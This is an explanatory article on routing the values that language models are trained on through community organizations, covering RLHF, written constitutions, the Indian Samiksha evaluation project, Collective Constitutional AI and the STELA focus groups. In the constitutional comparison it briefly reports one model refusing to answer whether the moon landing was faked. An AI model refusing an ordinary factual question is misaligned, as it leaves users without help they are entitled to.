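# Community organizations as intermediaries for gathering the values that AI systems are trained on

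## What does it mean to gather an AI system's values through community organizations?

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, need people's judgments about how a model should behave, such as which of two answers is better, what the model should refuse, and how it should handle questions on which people disagree. They usually get these judgments by hiring individuals or surveying the public. Less often, they go through community organizations, which are non-state, non-commercial bodies with standing ties to a group of people, such as charities, advocacy groups, congregations and language groups. The organization may introduce its members to the company, speak on their behalf, bring them together to deliberate, or keep the data they produce.

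Researchers generally treat this method as a branch of participatory AI, the practice of giving the people an AI system affects some say in its design or oversight. This much wider field includes work on chatbots, hospital software and city registers of algorithms, and most of what researchers know about working with community organizations comes from its projects.

### Where human values enter a language model

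In the first stage of training, called pre-training, a language model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, and it picks up the insults and falsehoods in that writing along with everything else. Developers then train it further toward the behaviour they want. People's values can enter through preference data, a written constitution, and the tests developers use to judge the result.

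Preference data record which of two or more answers people judged better. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of using these data, into four steps. First, annotators, the people who do the judging, rank several possible answers by some criterion, such as how harmful they are. Second, if more than one annotator judged the same answers, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority. Third, a second model, the reward model, learns from the rankings to score any answer, including those no annotator saw. Fourth, the developer adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often. A newer method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the rankings.

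All of this assumes that rankings reflect annotators' real preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that they often do not, because people will answer a question even when they have no opinion on it, or make one up on the spot. Removing the most inconsistent annotators from RLHF data reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. This problem affects every way of finding annotators. People with long experience of an issue may have more settled views on it, which would favour community organizations, but this is conjecture.

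A constitution is a written statement of principles that a developer uses to shape a model's behaviour. In January 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published a new one for its general-access models. Claude uses the document to produce training material, including sample conversations and rankings of possible responses. A model guided by the constitution now does the ranking that human annotators did in RLHF, so a single sentence in the constitution can affect a great many comparisons. OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose changes to it, dozens have contributed text, and some revisions came from public feedback.

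Outsiders can see little of how developers choose the values their models are trained on. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, reviewed the public documents on six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. The developers all aimed for models that are helpful, harmless and truthful, but the documents often left unclear who had chosen those aims and gave few details on how companies select annotators. Chalkidis also describes a growing reliance on model-generated feedback in place of human ratings. If that continues, a community that wants to influence a model may have more effect by changing a line in the constitution that guides this feedback than by supplying ratings.

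The third point of entry is testing. OpenAI, for example, has published test scenarios that cover as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible. Whoever writes a test makes value judgments in choosing the questions and deciding what counts as a good answer. However, a test affects a model only if the developer treats a low score as a fault to repair. The best-known attempt to bring community organizations into testing is Samiksha, an Indian project of Microsoft Research India, the data organization Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project, a US group that works on public input into AI. The project was meant to evaluate models, not to train them, and Karya reports that it collected over 20,000 real-world queries from community members.

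### How developers find people

The quickest way to find annotators is through a crowdwork platform, an online marketplace where people do small paid tasks such as rating a chatbot's answers. Pay and quality checks can distort what these workers report. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (Peter and Devlin, 2025) cites research in which annotators with heavy workloads put what they thought the client expected ahead of their own opinions. Hiring a more diverse workforce does little to prevent such distortion.

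A representative panel is a sample of individuals chosen to match a population on traits such as age, sex and region. Random selection uses a lottery to choose participants, so that neither the organizers nor the most eager volunteers decide who takes part. Other surveys aim for breadth. In 2025 OpenAI asked over 1,000 people worldwide how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company changed parts of the document where the two disagreed. A project with "community" in its name may also gather preferences from individuals. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, a large multilingual dataset of preferences from individual annotators in five countries.

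On the third route, the developer or a researcher working with it approaches an organization that already knows the people in question. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 participatory AI projects, drew on interviews with five researchers, and found that most recruitment went through organizations of some sort. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2023) examined 80 research articles and found that project leads had picked the participants in 74 of them. Only 6 had built relationships with community groups and used those relationships to help decide who took part. The gap may partly reflect the different projects reviewed, but it also suggests that researchers ask organizations for contacts far more readily than they share the choice of participants.

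A project can combine routes. For example, an organization could draw names at random from its membership list, or a national panel could ask organizations to help reach people who never answer surveys.

### What an organization does in the middle

A community organization can play four roles between an AI developer and the people whose values the developer wants to gather. As a recruiter, it passes a request to its members, who answer for themselves. Nonprofits did this for some of the researchers Kim and colleagues interviewed, by surveying their own communities. As a spokesperson, it states a position on behalf of a group. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori Data Sovereignty Network, which argues for the rights of Māori over their data. As a convener, it brings people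 together to work out what they think. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* reports that the partners in Samiksha gathered civil-society and domain representatives from communities across India. As a data holder, it has a say over who may use what a community has contributed. Smart and colleagues mention the First Nations Language Authority in Canada, which helps communities control access to their language data.

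One body can do several of these jobs at once, and the intermediary need not be a community organization. The Collective Intelligence Project is not one. It went to civil-society organizations because, by its own account, the hard part was finding an accessible way to get meaningful input from people on the ground.

In practice, it is easy to confuse recruiting people with speaking for them. Suppose a developer wants to know how a chatbot should talk about disability and asks a charity with several thousand disabled members. The charity could forward an invitation to its members, after which 200 of them compare two answers and 120 prefer the first, or its director could simply reply that disabled people prefer the first answer. Either way, the developer learns that the first answer won, but in the second case it doesn't learn about the 80 people who disagreed and has to take the director's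 word.

Coyne offers a way to identify what justification each of these needs. Annotators may be an *extension* of the designers, applying the company's view to cases its staff have no time for, in which case the company can overrule them whenever it likes. They may provide *evidence* about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they may have *authority*, so that their decision gives the developer a reason to act because of who they are, even if the developer disagrees.

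The 200 members provide evidence about a community's beliefs, and the developer has to ask whether they resemble the people it wants to learn about. The director, who knows the members well, might also provide evidence, which a developer could check by polling the members. But if the director claims authority, accuracy is not enough. Coyne thinks annotators can acquire authority when they are a random or representative selection of the population and the developer has agreed to be bound by them. A charity's members are seldom a random or representative selection, so its claim to authority would have to rest on something else, such as the members' consent or an elected leadership.

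The choice also affects the training data. If annotators are an extension of the company, the developer can reasonably treat a 60–40 split among them as noise and keep only the majority's answer. But if the aim is to learn what a community thinks, doing so discards part of the finding, because the split shows how the community's views are divided. A developer that grades members' ratings against its own answer key and drops those who score badly is using them as an extension of its staff, no matter who recruited them.

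### The case for the route, and the worries

Trust is a main reason to work through community organizations. One researcher told Kim and colleagues that how a university has treated a community in the past affects how that community sees its academics, and a request from a familiar charity is less affected by that history. Organizations also help a project reach more groups. Another interviewee knew of a colleague who had emailed dozens of local nonprofits without gaining a single collaboration, whereas one researcher reached many local groups through a group that organized them. Community organizations are also likely to know things that a developer's own staff don't. Oshiwambo, a language of northern Namibia and southern Angola, has at least five ways to say goodbye, and Smart and colleagues warn that automatic measures of a model's performance may miss such variants. If the relationship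 lasts, the developer can consult the same organization again when its model changes, and the organization can come back with complaints.

Gathering values through community organizations can bias the sample, because people who join an advocacy group or a congregation differ from those who do not. Researchers who rely on familiar contacts end up, in the words of one of Kim and colleagues' interviewees, "talking to the same people with the same interests". An organization can also decide which members hear about a project, so members who disagree with the leadership may never be invited. When an organization speaks for its members, it may misjudge their views. Delgado and colleagues warn that communities are not monolithic and that one person may not know what another in a similar position would want. Taking part also burdens small staffs, who have to organize meetings and explain the project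 on top of their normal work. Finally, either side can capture the process for its own ends. A nonprofit may present its own agenda as its members' view. A developer that pays a nonprofit may face milder criticism from it, or may use the nonprofit's reputation to legitimize decisions already made.

### How common such projects are

Nobody has a full count of AI projects that work with communities. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) comes closest, with a public atlas of 131 projects compiled from project websites, research papers and government pages, starting from an earlier review of 95 projects. To qualify, a project needed an AI system and a documented way for affected people, their representatives or frontline workers to influence decisions about it. Ordinary user testing did not count.

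The projects differ a good deal. Mushkani classes 39 as community-led, 26 as co-design and 22 as participatory governance, with smaller numbers of consultations and audits. Healthcare, public administration, assistive technology and the documentation of human rights abuses are among the most frequent subjects. Nearly three-quarters of the projects, 96, began in 2021 or later. Mushkani also recorded the stages of an AI system's life at which people took part, and a project could count at several:

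| Stage at which people took part | Projects (of 131) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what problem to work on | 85 | 65% |
| Governance | 72 | 55% |
| Evaluation | 57 | 44% |
| Data collection | 37 | 28% |
| Deployment | 33 | 25% |
| Design | 24 | 18% |
| Model training | 16 | 12% |
| Model development | 9 | 7% |

Most of these projects were not about training a model's values. Even the 16 in the training row may not have been, because the atlas covers all kinds of machine learning, including tools that diagnose crop problems for small farmers. The shares also describe only the projects in the atlas, not projects worldwide. Mushkani searched mainly in English and German, half the entries come from North America and Europe, and a local project with no website in either language was unlikely to be included.

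A project in Montréal used values gathered through community organizations to train a model. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), a doctoral thesis, describes two years of work with 30 such organizations on what makes a public space inclusive. Participants came up with 634 concepts, which the project condensed into six criteria, and the resulting dataset holds 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images. Mushkani used it to fine-tune Stable Diffusion XL, a model that makes pictures from text, by direct preference optimization (DPO). Residents at a workshop then compared the new version with the original. Of their 2,100 judgments, more than half (1,100) were neutral, and the rest favoured the new version by 700 to 300. The project covered only images of public spaces, and a community's values would be harder to reduce to six criteria for a model that answers questions about religion or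 politics.

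## How does such a project work, step by step?

Samiksha, the Indian testing project mentioned above, is a good example because its partners published what went wrong along with their results. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's first stage, a pilot on health questions that ran from June to August 2025. The Collective Intelligence Project developed the community-centred design, Karya recruited the workers and collected the data, and Microsoft Research India advised on method.

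Before Samiksha, Karya and Microsoft tested models together for *Pariksha* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024). Karya's workers, who come from every Indian state, made 90,000 judgments of 30 models in 10 languages. Samiksha kept the paid workers but added a step before their work, in which community organizations were interviewed about what people ask and what a good answer looks like.

### Interviewing the organizations

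The researchers emailed healthcare organizations that work closely with communities in India, and five took part: ARMMAN, Eka Care, iLab, KHPT and KhushiBaby. Each chose its own representative. Four of the five had already deployed a chatbot, so they had seen the questions people send and the ways a chatbot can fail. One had built a chatbot that few people used, because healthcare workers preferred to ask a colleague or search the web. This experience made the organizations useful informants, but it also means the researchers heard mostly from groups that already thought chatbots had a place in health advice.

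The team had planned highly structured interviews in which each representative would supply sample questions and ideal answers. It soon dropped this plan because the organizations, though willing to help, could manage only a few hour-long sessions and had no capacity to write out answers or grade them in detail. The researchers switched to open conversations, with one of them leading and another taking notes, and revised their questions after each interview until they stopped hearing anything new. This took less work from the organizations but left the researchers with much more to interpret. They sorted their notes into 15 themes and merged these into eight topics, such as maternal health, chronic conditions and care of older relatives, plus a catch-all.

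They also asked the organizations what makes an answer good or bad. The organizations wanted a chatbot to begin by asking for missing details, since people often leave them out. They also wanted it to use familiar language, reassure without acting like a doctor, and consider the person's family and social situation. They disagreed on some points. One organization favoured reassuring and perhaps slightly optimistic answers, which might tell the patient that the medicine will help and direct them to a nearby clinic, while another wanted complete facts with references. The organizations reported that community health workers liked short answers, while patients and carers liked longer and more comforting ones.

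The researchers drew four criteria from this: whether the answer is clear and fluent, whether it is helpful and relevant, whether it seems accurate, and whether it is complete without being wordy.

That step left out a lot. The four criteria would suit almost any chatbot test in any country, and none mentions family or custom. The pilot tested only single answers, so it could not cover the wish for a chatbot that asks questions first. The data also don't show the disagreement about reassurance, because a rater who marks an answer as helpful could be siding with either organization. Hamna and colleagues present the criteria as a broad lens and not a rigid standard. That is reasonable for a first test, but a developer could not tell from the scores which organization's view had prevailed.

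### Writing the questions

The representatives stressed that their experience did not replace input from users, so the project next gathered input from individuals. Karya recruited 15 data workers, five native speakers each of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, and paid them for each task, while the organizations gave their time for free. The workers were between 19 and 36 years old, and 11 were women. All used chatbots regularly, and all but one had studied at university level. They did not represent the range of people in the low-income and rural communities that many such organizations serve.

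For each topic, a worker wrote five or six questions they might ask a doctor, nurse or pharmacist, though they could skip topics. This produced 270 questions per language, or 810 in total. One worker asked whether eating papaya leaves helps with dengue, as some people claim. Another wrote that the older women at home say a newborn should be breastfed immediately but doctors at the hospital prevent it, and asked what the family should do. Answering that question requires both medical knowledge and a judgment about how much weight a mother should give to her elders. Medical exams, which many health benchmarks draw on, don't usually test that judgment.

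The workers were used to recording speech, transcribing and translating, and at first they found the open-ended task difficult. Coordinators helped with training sessions, individual tutoring and example questions, but the examples influenced what the workers wrote. After seeing one about snakebite, several workers wrote about rat bites. Another example, about pregnant women avoiding mango and jackfruit, may have inspired the question about papaya leaves. Coordinators also steered workers away from questions that sounded generic or like a textbook. The 810 questions therefore partly reflect what the staff had in mind. They also tended to be less urgent than the questions people ask when something is wrong.

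A second set of questions was meant to help with this. Two organizations had shared real questions from their chatbot users, with the users' consent. The team selected 260 in English, and the workers translated each into the three languages and adapted it to local circumstances, producing 780 versions. The team used none of them. Many came from the middle of a longer conversation and made little sense alone. Others named medicines or government schemes specific to one region, and phrases such as "how to take the shadow pill" were too hard for workers without medical training.

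As a result, the only questions that came directly from the organizations' users never reached a model. The organizations' remaining contribution was the topics, some examples and the criteria. It is hard to know how much difference even these made, because the pilot had no comparison group of workers who wrote questions without them. The most distinctive questions seem to come more from the workers' own lives than from the topic list.

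### Judging the answers

The team put the 810 questions to three models: Sarvam-M (from the Indian company Sarvam), Qwen3-235B (Alibaba), and Llama 3.1 405B (Meta). It didn't write correct answers to compare the models' responses with, because reliable ones would have taken experts a great deal of time and many of the questions had no single right answer.

A group of 23 data workers, 12 of whom had also written questions, judged the models' answers in two ways. In single-answer rating, they marked each answer "yes", "somewhat" or "no" on each of the four criteria. In head-to-head comparison, they saw two answers to the same question and chose the better one based on personal preference, without guidance on what makes an answer good. They recorded spoken explanations for their choices. The team then had two AI models, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, do the same judging from written instructions. If AI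 judges could replace people, a project could test far more models for the same money.

People ranked Qwen3 first, Sarvam-M second and Llama last. Both AI judges, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, also placed Llama last, but GPT-4o put Sarvam-M first in the head-to-head comparisons. Sarvam-M chose Qwen3's answers over its own, so it showed no sign of favouring itself.

The agreement was much weaker for individual answers. Hamna and colleagues measured it with a correlation, which is 1 when two judges' scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Each AI judge's scores had a correlation of about 0.13 with people's scores and about 0.40 with the other AI judge's scores. For helpfulness, the correlation between people and Sarvam-M was 0.02, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A developer relying on the AI judges would have correctly identified the weakest model but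 learned very little about which answers people found helpful.

The AI judges also gave nearly everything close to full marks. Across the four criteria, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) was 0.273 for people and 0.066 for the AI judges, so people's scores varied about four times as much. Another calculation in the same paper, based on the score distributions for each judge and language, gives 0.29 and 0.04, a ratio of about seven.

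Hamna and colleagues interpret the wider spread as a sign that people noticed more problems, such as missing information, subtle factual errors and awkward language. That is plausible, but the spread would also be wide if the 23 people each used the three-point scale differently. Also, when one judge gives almost everything the same score, its correlation with anyone else is likely to be low. A low correlation doesn't show who was right, either. The workers said they found accuracy hard to judge, and on a question about drug safety the AI judge may well have been more accurate.

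### The full-scale version

*Samiksha*, by Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, describes the larger project that followed. It has 23,785 questions in 11 languages (ten Indian languages and Indian English) on health, law, education and finance. The researchers interviewed 14 organizations and tested 17 models. People made about 150,000 assessments of 14 of the models. The Collective Intelligence Project instead reports more than 25,000 questions in six domains and over 100,000 manual evaluations. The two counts may come from different stages of the work.

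The team changed the criteria in response to the pilot. Raters now ticked specific faults in an answer's content, such as irrelevant information or missing details, instead of giving an overall verdict. An answer with no faults scored 3, one with a single fault scored 2, and anything worse scored 1. The team replaced the question about accuracy with one about trust, which asked whether the rater would rely on the answer completely, only after checking it, or only with an expert. They also added a question about whether the answer showed an understanding of the rater's local context, which brought back something the organizations had asked for in the pilot. The models' scores differed more on this question than on any other criterion, with a gap of 0.30 points between the best and the worst.

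The raters' comments show what they meant by local context. Some models answered questions in Bengali as if the person lived in Bangladesh, recommending payment services used there instead of Indian ones. The test gave the models no information about where the person was, so its design is partly to blame, though a good answer could have included a question about location.

The organizations returned near the end, when 11 experts from six organizations discussed sample answers in workshops. Health experts objected to answers that mention yoga or home remedies alongside advice to see a doctor, because a frightened patient may try the remedy first and delay care. A participant from Nagaland, in India's far northeast, pointed out that models recommend digital and AI courses as safe career choices, while many young people there hope to move to a bigger city and train in beauty and spa work. The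 pilot's four criteria could not record everything that comments like these reveal about values. The workshops dealt mainly with English questions and answers, which Bhat and colleagues acknowledge limited what they could learn about other languages.

An example from the Collective Intelligence Project shows how two organizations might improve the same answer differently. A woman writes, in a mixture of Hindi and English, that her husband sometimes hits her. She does not want to send him to jail and asks how she can stay safe. A chatbot replies in English, citing the domestic violence law and telling her how to file a complaint. A helpline counsellor might instead give her the number of a confidential 24-hour line. A legal organization might explain that a court can order her husband not to harm her, and that this is different from sending him to jail. Both suggestions respect what she asked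 for, but somebody has to decide which comes first.

### The GPT-5 paradox

In the full-scale results, GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, ranked first with the AI judges but last of the 14 models with people who rated one answer at a time. Bhat and colleagues call this the "GPT-5 paradox" and suspect that AI judges favour something in the way GPT-5 writes. Its answers tended to be long and full of jargon, with little practical advice for someone in India.

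But when people compared two answers side by side, GPT-5 came second, just behind Google's Gemma 3. People's rankings therefore depended on how the researchers asked, so the disagreement isn't only between people and machines. The scoring may explain part of this. An answer with two small faults gets the lowest mark for content however thorough it is, but a rater comparing two answers can decide that thoroughness makes up for the faults. The single-answer ratings were also close, with 0.25 points on a three-point scale between first place and last.

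Training a model on Samiksha's comparisons would push it towards answers like GPT-5's, while training it on the single-answer ratings would push it away from them, even though a developer could truthfully claim to be following Indian users in either case.

The ratings did contain some signal, however. The team had two people judge each of tens of thousands of items. When the models were ranked separately by the first and second judgments, the top three were the same and in the same order, with moderate disagreement further down.

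### What has become of the results

According to Karya's *End of The Year 2025* (2025), the partners launched the results in December 2025 for researchers, policymakers and companies that build models. A leaderboard and sample questions are public, but the full set of questions does not appear to be available for download. The full set needs careful handling because a model can score well without having improved if test questions end up in its training data. The team mostly chose open models to reduce this risk.

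The clearest sign of interest from a developer is a related project that Anthropic announced in February 2026. Anthropic said it was working with Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project on tests of how well models handle tasks in areas such as agriculture and law. Experts from Indian nonprofits, including Digital Green and Adalat AI, are taking part. Anthropic said the work would inform how it improves future models for speakers of Indian languages, and that it intended to publish the tests. Karya's *Evaluating AI Across Agriculture and Law Using Community and Expert Input* describes the work as still in progress, and no results seem to have come out by early December 2026. No developer appears to have announced a change to a model because of Samiksha itself.

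### From judgments to a training signal

Although Samiksha only tests models, its head-to-head comparisons already have the form that RLHF needs: a question, two answers and a choice. To train on them, a developer would fit a reward model to the choices. The usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, connects the reward model's scores to what people chose:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

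rA and rB are the scores of answers A and B. The formula gives a 50% probability that people will choose A if the scores are equal, about 73% if A scores one point higher, and about 88% if A scores two points higher. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. If many people have judged a single pair of answers, the best fit is the difference in scores that reproduces the actual split. Samiksha's leaderboard for head-to-head comparisons uses Elo ratings, which rest on the same idea but give one score to each model instead of each answer.

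The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. It therefore cannot represent a judgment that both answers are bad. In the full-scale version of Samiksha, people chose "both are bad" in 23.8% of comparisons, most often on health, and "both are good" in only 0.6%. A developer using the standard method would have to discard these judgments or treat them as ties, and would lose what may be the most important thing the raters had to say.

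A project can also use the data indirectly, to calibrate an AI judge. When the team showed Sarvam-M examples of human ratings before asking it to judge, its ranking of the models moved much closer to people's, and GPT-5 fell from first place to sixth. The other judge they tried this with, a Qwen3 model, already agreed fairly well with people and improved only slightly. Where an AI model does the ranking in training, a few well-chosen community judgments could therefore make a large difference. Bhat and colleagues warn that using AI judges in training is risky without such calibration and constant checks.

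### Why recruiting a community may change little

Suppose a developer asks 1,000 people which of two answers, A or B, they prefer. Group 1 has 900 people, and 630 of them (70%) prefer A. Group 2 has 100 people recruited by a community organization, and only 20 of them prefer A. Overall, 650 of the 1,000 people prefer A. A reward model trained without group labels learns to score A higher.

If the developer gives the two groups equal weight, support for A is the average of 70% and 20%, or 45%, so the model learns that B is better even though nobody has changed their mind. The table shows how the result depends on the weights.

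| How the developer counts | Weight of group 1 | Weight of group 2 | Support for A | rA − rB | Model learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person equally | 90% | 10% | 65% | +0.62 | A |
| Group 2 raised to 40% | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0 | No preference |
| Each group equally | 50% | 50% | 45% | −0.20 | B |
| Group 1 only | 100% | 0% | 70% | +0.85 | A |
| Group 2 only | 0% | 100% | 20% | −1.39 | B |

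When each person counts equally, group 2 cannot win even if all 100 of its members oppose A, because overall support for A would still be 63%. If opinions stayed split as before, the organization would have to recruit 600 people instead of 100 to reach a tie.

The rest of the training process can widen the gap. When developers adjust the language model to the scores, they penalize it for moving too far from its original behaviour. Suppose the model was at first equally likely to give A or B, and the penalty has a strength of 0.1, a common setting. In theory, the odds of the fully trained model giving A rather than B are (65/35)^10, or about 490 to 1. Users would almost never see B, even though 35% of the raters preferred it.

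Equal weights are not neutral, because in the example they make each member of group 2 count nine times as much as a member of group 1. They also magnify the effect of chance in small groups. With 100 people in group 2, the figure of 20% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, but with ten people it would be about 13. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a group, and equal weights give any organization a reason to argue that its own members are one.

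Alternatively, the developer can keep the groups' data separate and choose a rule afterwards. It could train a reward model for each group and tailor answers to the community that people say they belong to. It could choose the answer with more support in the group that likes it least. That would be B, which has 30% support in group 1, while A has 20% in group 2. Or it could conclude from the split that neither answer is good enough and write a third, as in the earlier example, where a reply to the woman could offer both the helpline and the court order.

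All of this requires labeling each judgment with the group it came from. Samiksha organizes its questions by language and has roughly the same number in each. This is already a form of equal weighting, since Assamese counts for as much as Hindi, which has many times more speakers. But a developer could not use the ratings to give more weight to a particular organization's members, because Karya recruited the raters and the organizations' members did not take part as a group.

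## What have polls, panels and paid focus groups achieved without community organizations?

Most attempts to bring the public's values into language models have not involved community organizations. Developers have bought access to survey panels, paid agencies to recruit focus groups, or funded researchers to test new ways of voting. Several of these projects reached about 1,000 people, and one trained a language model on what its participants said, which Samiksha has not done. Anyone who proposes working through community organizations therefore has to explain what the organizations would add.

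### A constitution from 1,000 Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them, then trained a model on the winning rules. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment. The researchers believe it produced the first language model fine-tuned on principles that members of the public supplied together.

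PureSpectrum, a survey company, provided 1,002 people chosen to match the adult population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers relied on the company's demographic tools and could not match the sample by race. They also turned away people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They thought the filter would do little harm, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But that figure suggests the filter may have excluded a large minority of adults, and a chatbot can affect people who have never heard of one. For communities with little experience of AI, Huang and colleagues recommend more explanation and more time for discussion, which a familiar local organization might be well suited to provide.

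The participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's short statements and can add their own. Each person had to vote on 30 statements before writing one, which cut down on duplicates and nonsense. Because people in earlier pilots had often been confused without examples, the researchers supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's own constitution. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that no constitution could meet, such as having the AI report illegal activity, which left 275 statements.

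To turn the votes into a constitution, the researchers first used software to sort the voters into groups with similar opinions, which produced one group of 708 people and one of 386. (These add up to 1,094, which is more than the stated sample.) The researchers then ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, a score that is high only when every opinion group supports a statement, and worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas. They chose that number to match Anthropic's constitution because they wanted to use the company's training method unaltered. Finally, they merged overlapping statements and reworded each one as an instruction for comparing answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

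The participants agreed with each other surprisingly often. On the median statement, the share who agreed and the share who disagreed were 75 percentage points apart. This is probably partly because the statements were so general. Nearly everyone wants a respectful chatbot, but people can still disagree about whether a particular answer is respectful, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. The winning principles all counted equally, although people surely cared more about some than others, and nobody voted on what the model should do when two principles conflict.

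The legal paper *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the method as a kind of majority rule. This is a little unfair, since a statement that most participants liked could still fail if the smaller opinion group rejected it. But that rule protects only groups that the software detects. A community that makes up 1% of American adults would have had about ten members in the sample, too few to show up as an opinion group when the smaller of the two groups had 386.

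### How the public's model compared

Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. One used the public's constitution, and the other used Anthropic's, published in May 2023. Both models also learned from the same human ratings of helpfulness, so the public's principles replaced only one source of values in the training.

The two constitutions shared about half of their concepts. The public's version had more on objectivity and impartiality, and more on making answers easy to understand and suitable for people with disabilities. Over half of its principles described good behaviour, whereas Anthropic's concentrated on what to avoid.

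The two models did equally well on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of BBQ, which checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question leaves out the facts needed to answer it. The improvement was comparatively large on disability.

On OpinionQA, which compares a model's answers to survey questions with those of Americans of different political views, the public's model resembled every political group slightly less than Anthropic's did, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, probably because of its principles on impartiality. People who write rules for a chatbot may not want it to answer as they would. A developer that trains a model to imitate a community's survey answers may therefore be giving that community a model it would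 not have asked for.

Paid raters who talked to both models found little difference between them. The gap in helpfulness scores was well within the margin of error. On a second measure the models were 22 Elo points apart, meaning raters would prefer one in about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this measure "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another, so it is unclear which model did better on it.

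The differences were easier to see in individual answers. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained at length why scientists think it was real, while Anthropic's refused to answer. When they complained about a shopper with too many items in the express checkout line, the public's model suggested giving people the benefit of the doubt, while Anthropic's replied that judging someone's shopping would not be constructive.

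These examples fit the two constitutions, but two of the researchers wrote the prompts to bring out differences. Nobody measured how closely either model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on writing and testing constitutions, noted that this was still an open question for models trained this way. The participants also voted without seeing examples of how a model might behave, and they could not discuss the statements with each other.

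The models in the experiment shared their design with Claude Instant 1.2, a 2023 model that Anthropic has long since replaced. Anthropic has also changed the kind of constitution it uses. The 2023 method relied on a list of separate principles, so a participant could write one sentence, others could vote on it, and it could go into training almost unchanged. The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 consists mainly of explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, with firm rules for some high-stakes cases. A connected set of reasons is much harder to write by vote. People who want to change such a document would probably need to explain what is wrong with a reason, and a discussion gives them more room to do that than a poll.

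### Paid discussion groups

Researchers at Google DeepMind used group discussion, which the Anthropic experiment lacked. Between December 2022 and March 2023 they held eight online focus groups with 44 people in the United States: 12 recruited as women, 9 as Latina/o/x people, 11 as African Americans and 12 as Southeast Asians. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) calls the process "community-centred", but the communities were demographic categories. An outside vendor recruited the participants, and nobody took part on behalf of an organization. Participants were anonymous to the researchers, apart from their faces on video, and each went by two letters during the sessions. STELA is therefore evidence about paid group discussion, but it cannot show whether community organizations would have found different people or raised different concerns.

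The researchers wanted people to react to concrete examples. Experts first listed the kinds of hostile language that each group encounters online. The researchers then used a language model to generate conversations between a user and a chatbot based on these lists. For each session, they picked six to ten conversations that were neither clearly harmless nor clearly offensive. Participants rated the conversations for appropriateness, discussed them for 90 minutes in groups of four to six with a professional moderator, and rated them again. Each community had two sessions. At the first, the moderator also asked what the examples had missed, and the researchers used the answers to prepare the second.

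In one conversation, a user from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship for a doctorate at Berkeley. The chatbot first answers that the user is probably eligible. After the user mentions five years of work as a software engineer, it answers that such a person no longer counts as underprivileged. A participant worried that an answer like this could immediately put someone off higher education. In another conversation, the low number of African Americans in technology is attributed to their lack of access to computers and the internet. A participant called this partly correct but pointed out that states don't give black schools the same services.

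Two of the researchers turned such remarks into rules. When a participant said that an answer "came off as judgmental and mean", for example, they wrote the rule that a chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user. They combined similar rules from different sessions, and outside experts checked the wording against what people had said. This produced 38 rules. The participants did not propose rules, and the researchers did not ask them to reach a consensus.

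Bergman and colleagues compared the result with the published rules for Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 2 and Sparrow, an earlier DeepMind chatbot. They assigned every rule to one or more of ten categories. The table shows how the assignments divide among seven of those categories. "Humble" covers rules against sounding too certain or making assumptions about the user.

| Category | STELA (38 rules) | Claude (57 rules) | Sparrow (23 rules) | Llama 2 (11 rules) |
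|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Helpful | 19% | 5% | 17% | 7% |
| Humble | 13% | 5% | 4% | 0% |
| Factual | 11% | 2% | 8% | 7% |
| Harmless | 11% | 30% | 38% | 73% |
| Honest | 11% | 16% | 21% | 0% |
| Rights-respecting | 0% | 11% | 0% | 13% |

STELA's 38 rules have 47 category assignments because a rule can belong to several categories. Impartiality accounts for 10 of those assignments (21%), so about a quarter of the rules concern it. Participants in every focus group wanted unbiased answers, and some found it inappropriate for a chatbot to treat one culture as the norm.

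This agrees with the Anthropic experiment, in which the public's constitution also put more weight on impartiality. The agreement has some value because one project counted the votes of about 1,000 people and the other listened to 44. But both compared the public's wishes with the same 2023 Anthropic document, so they found the same gap.

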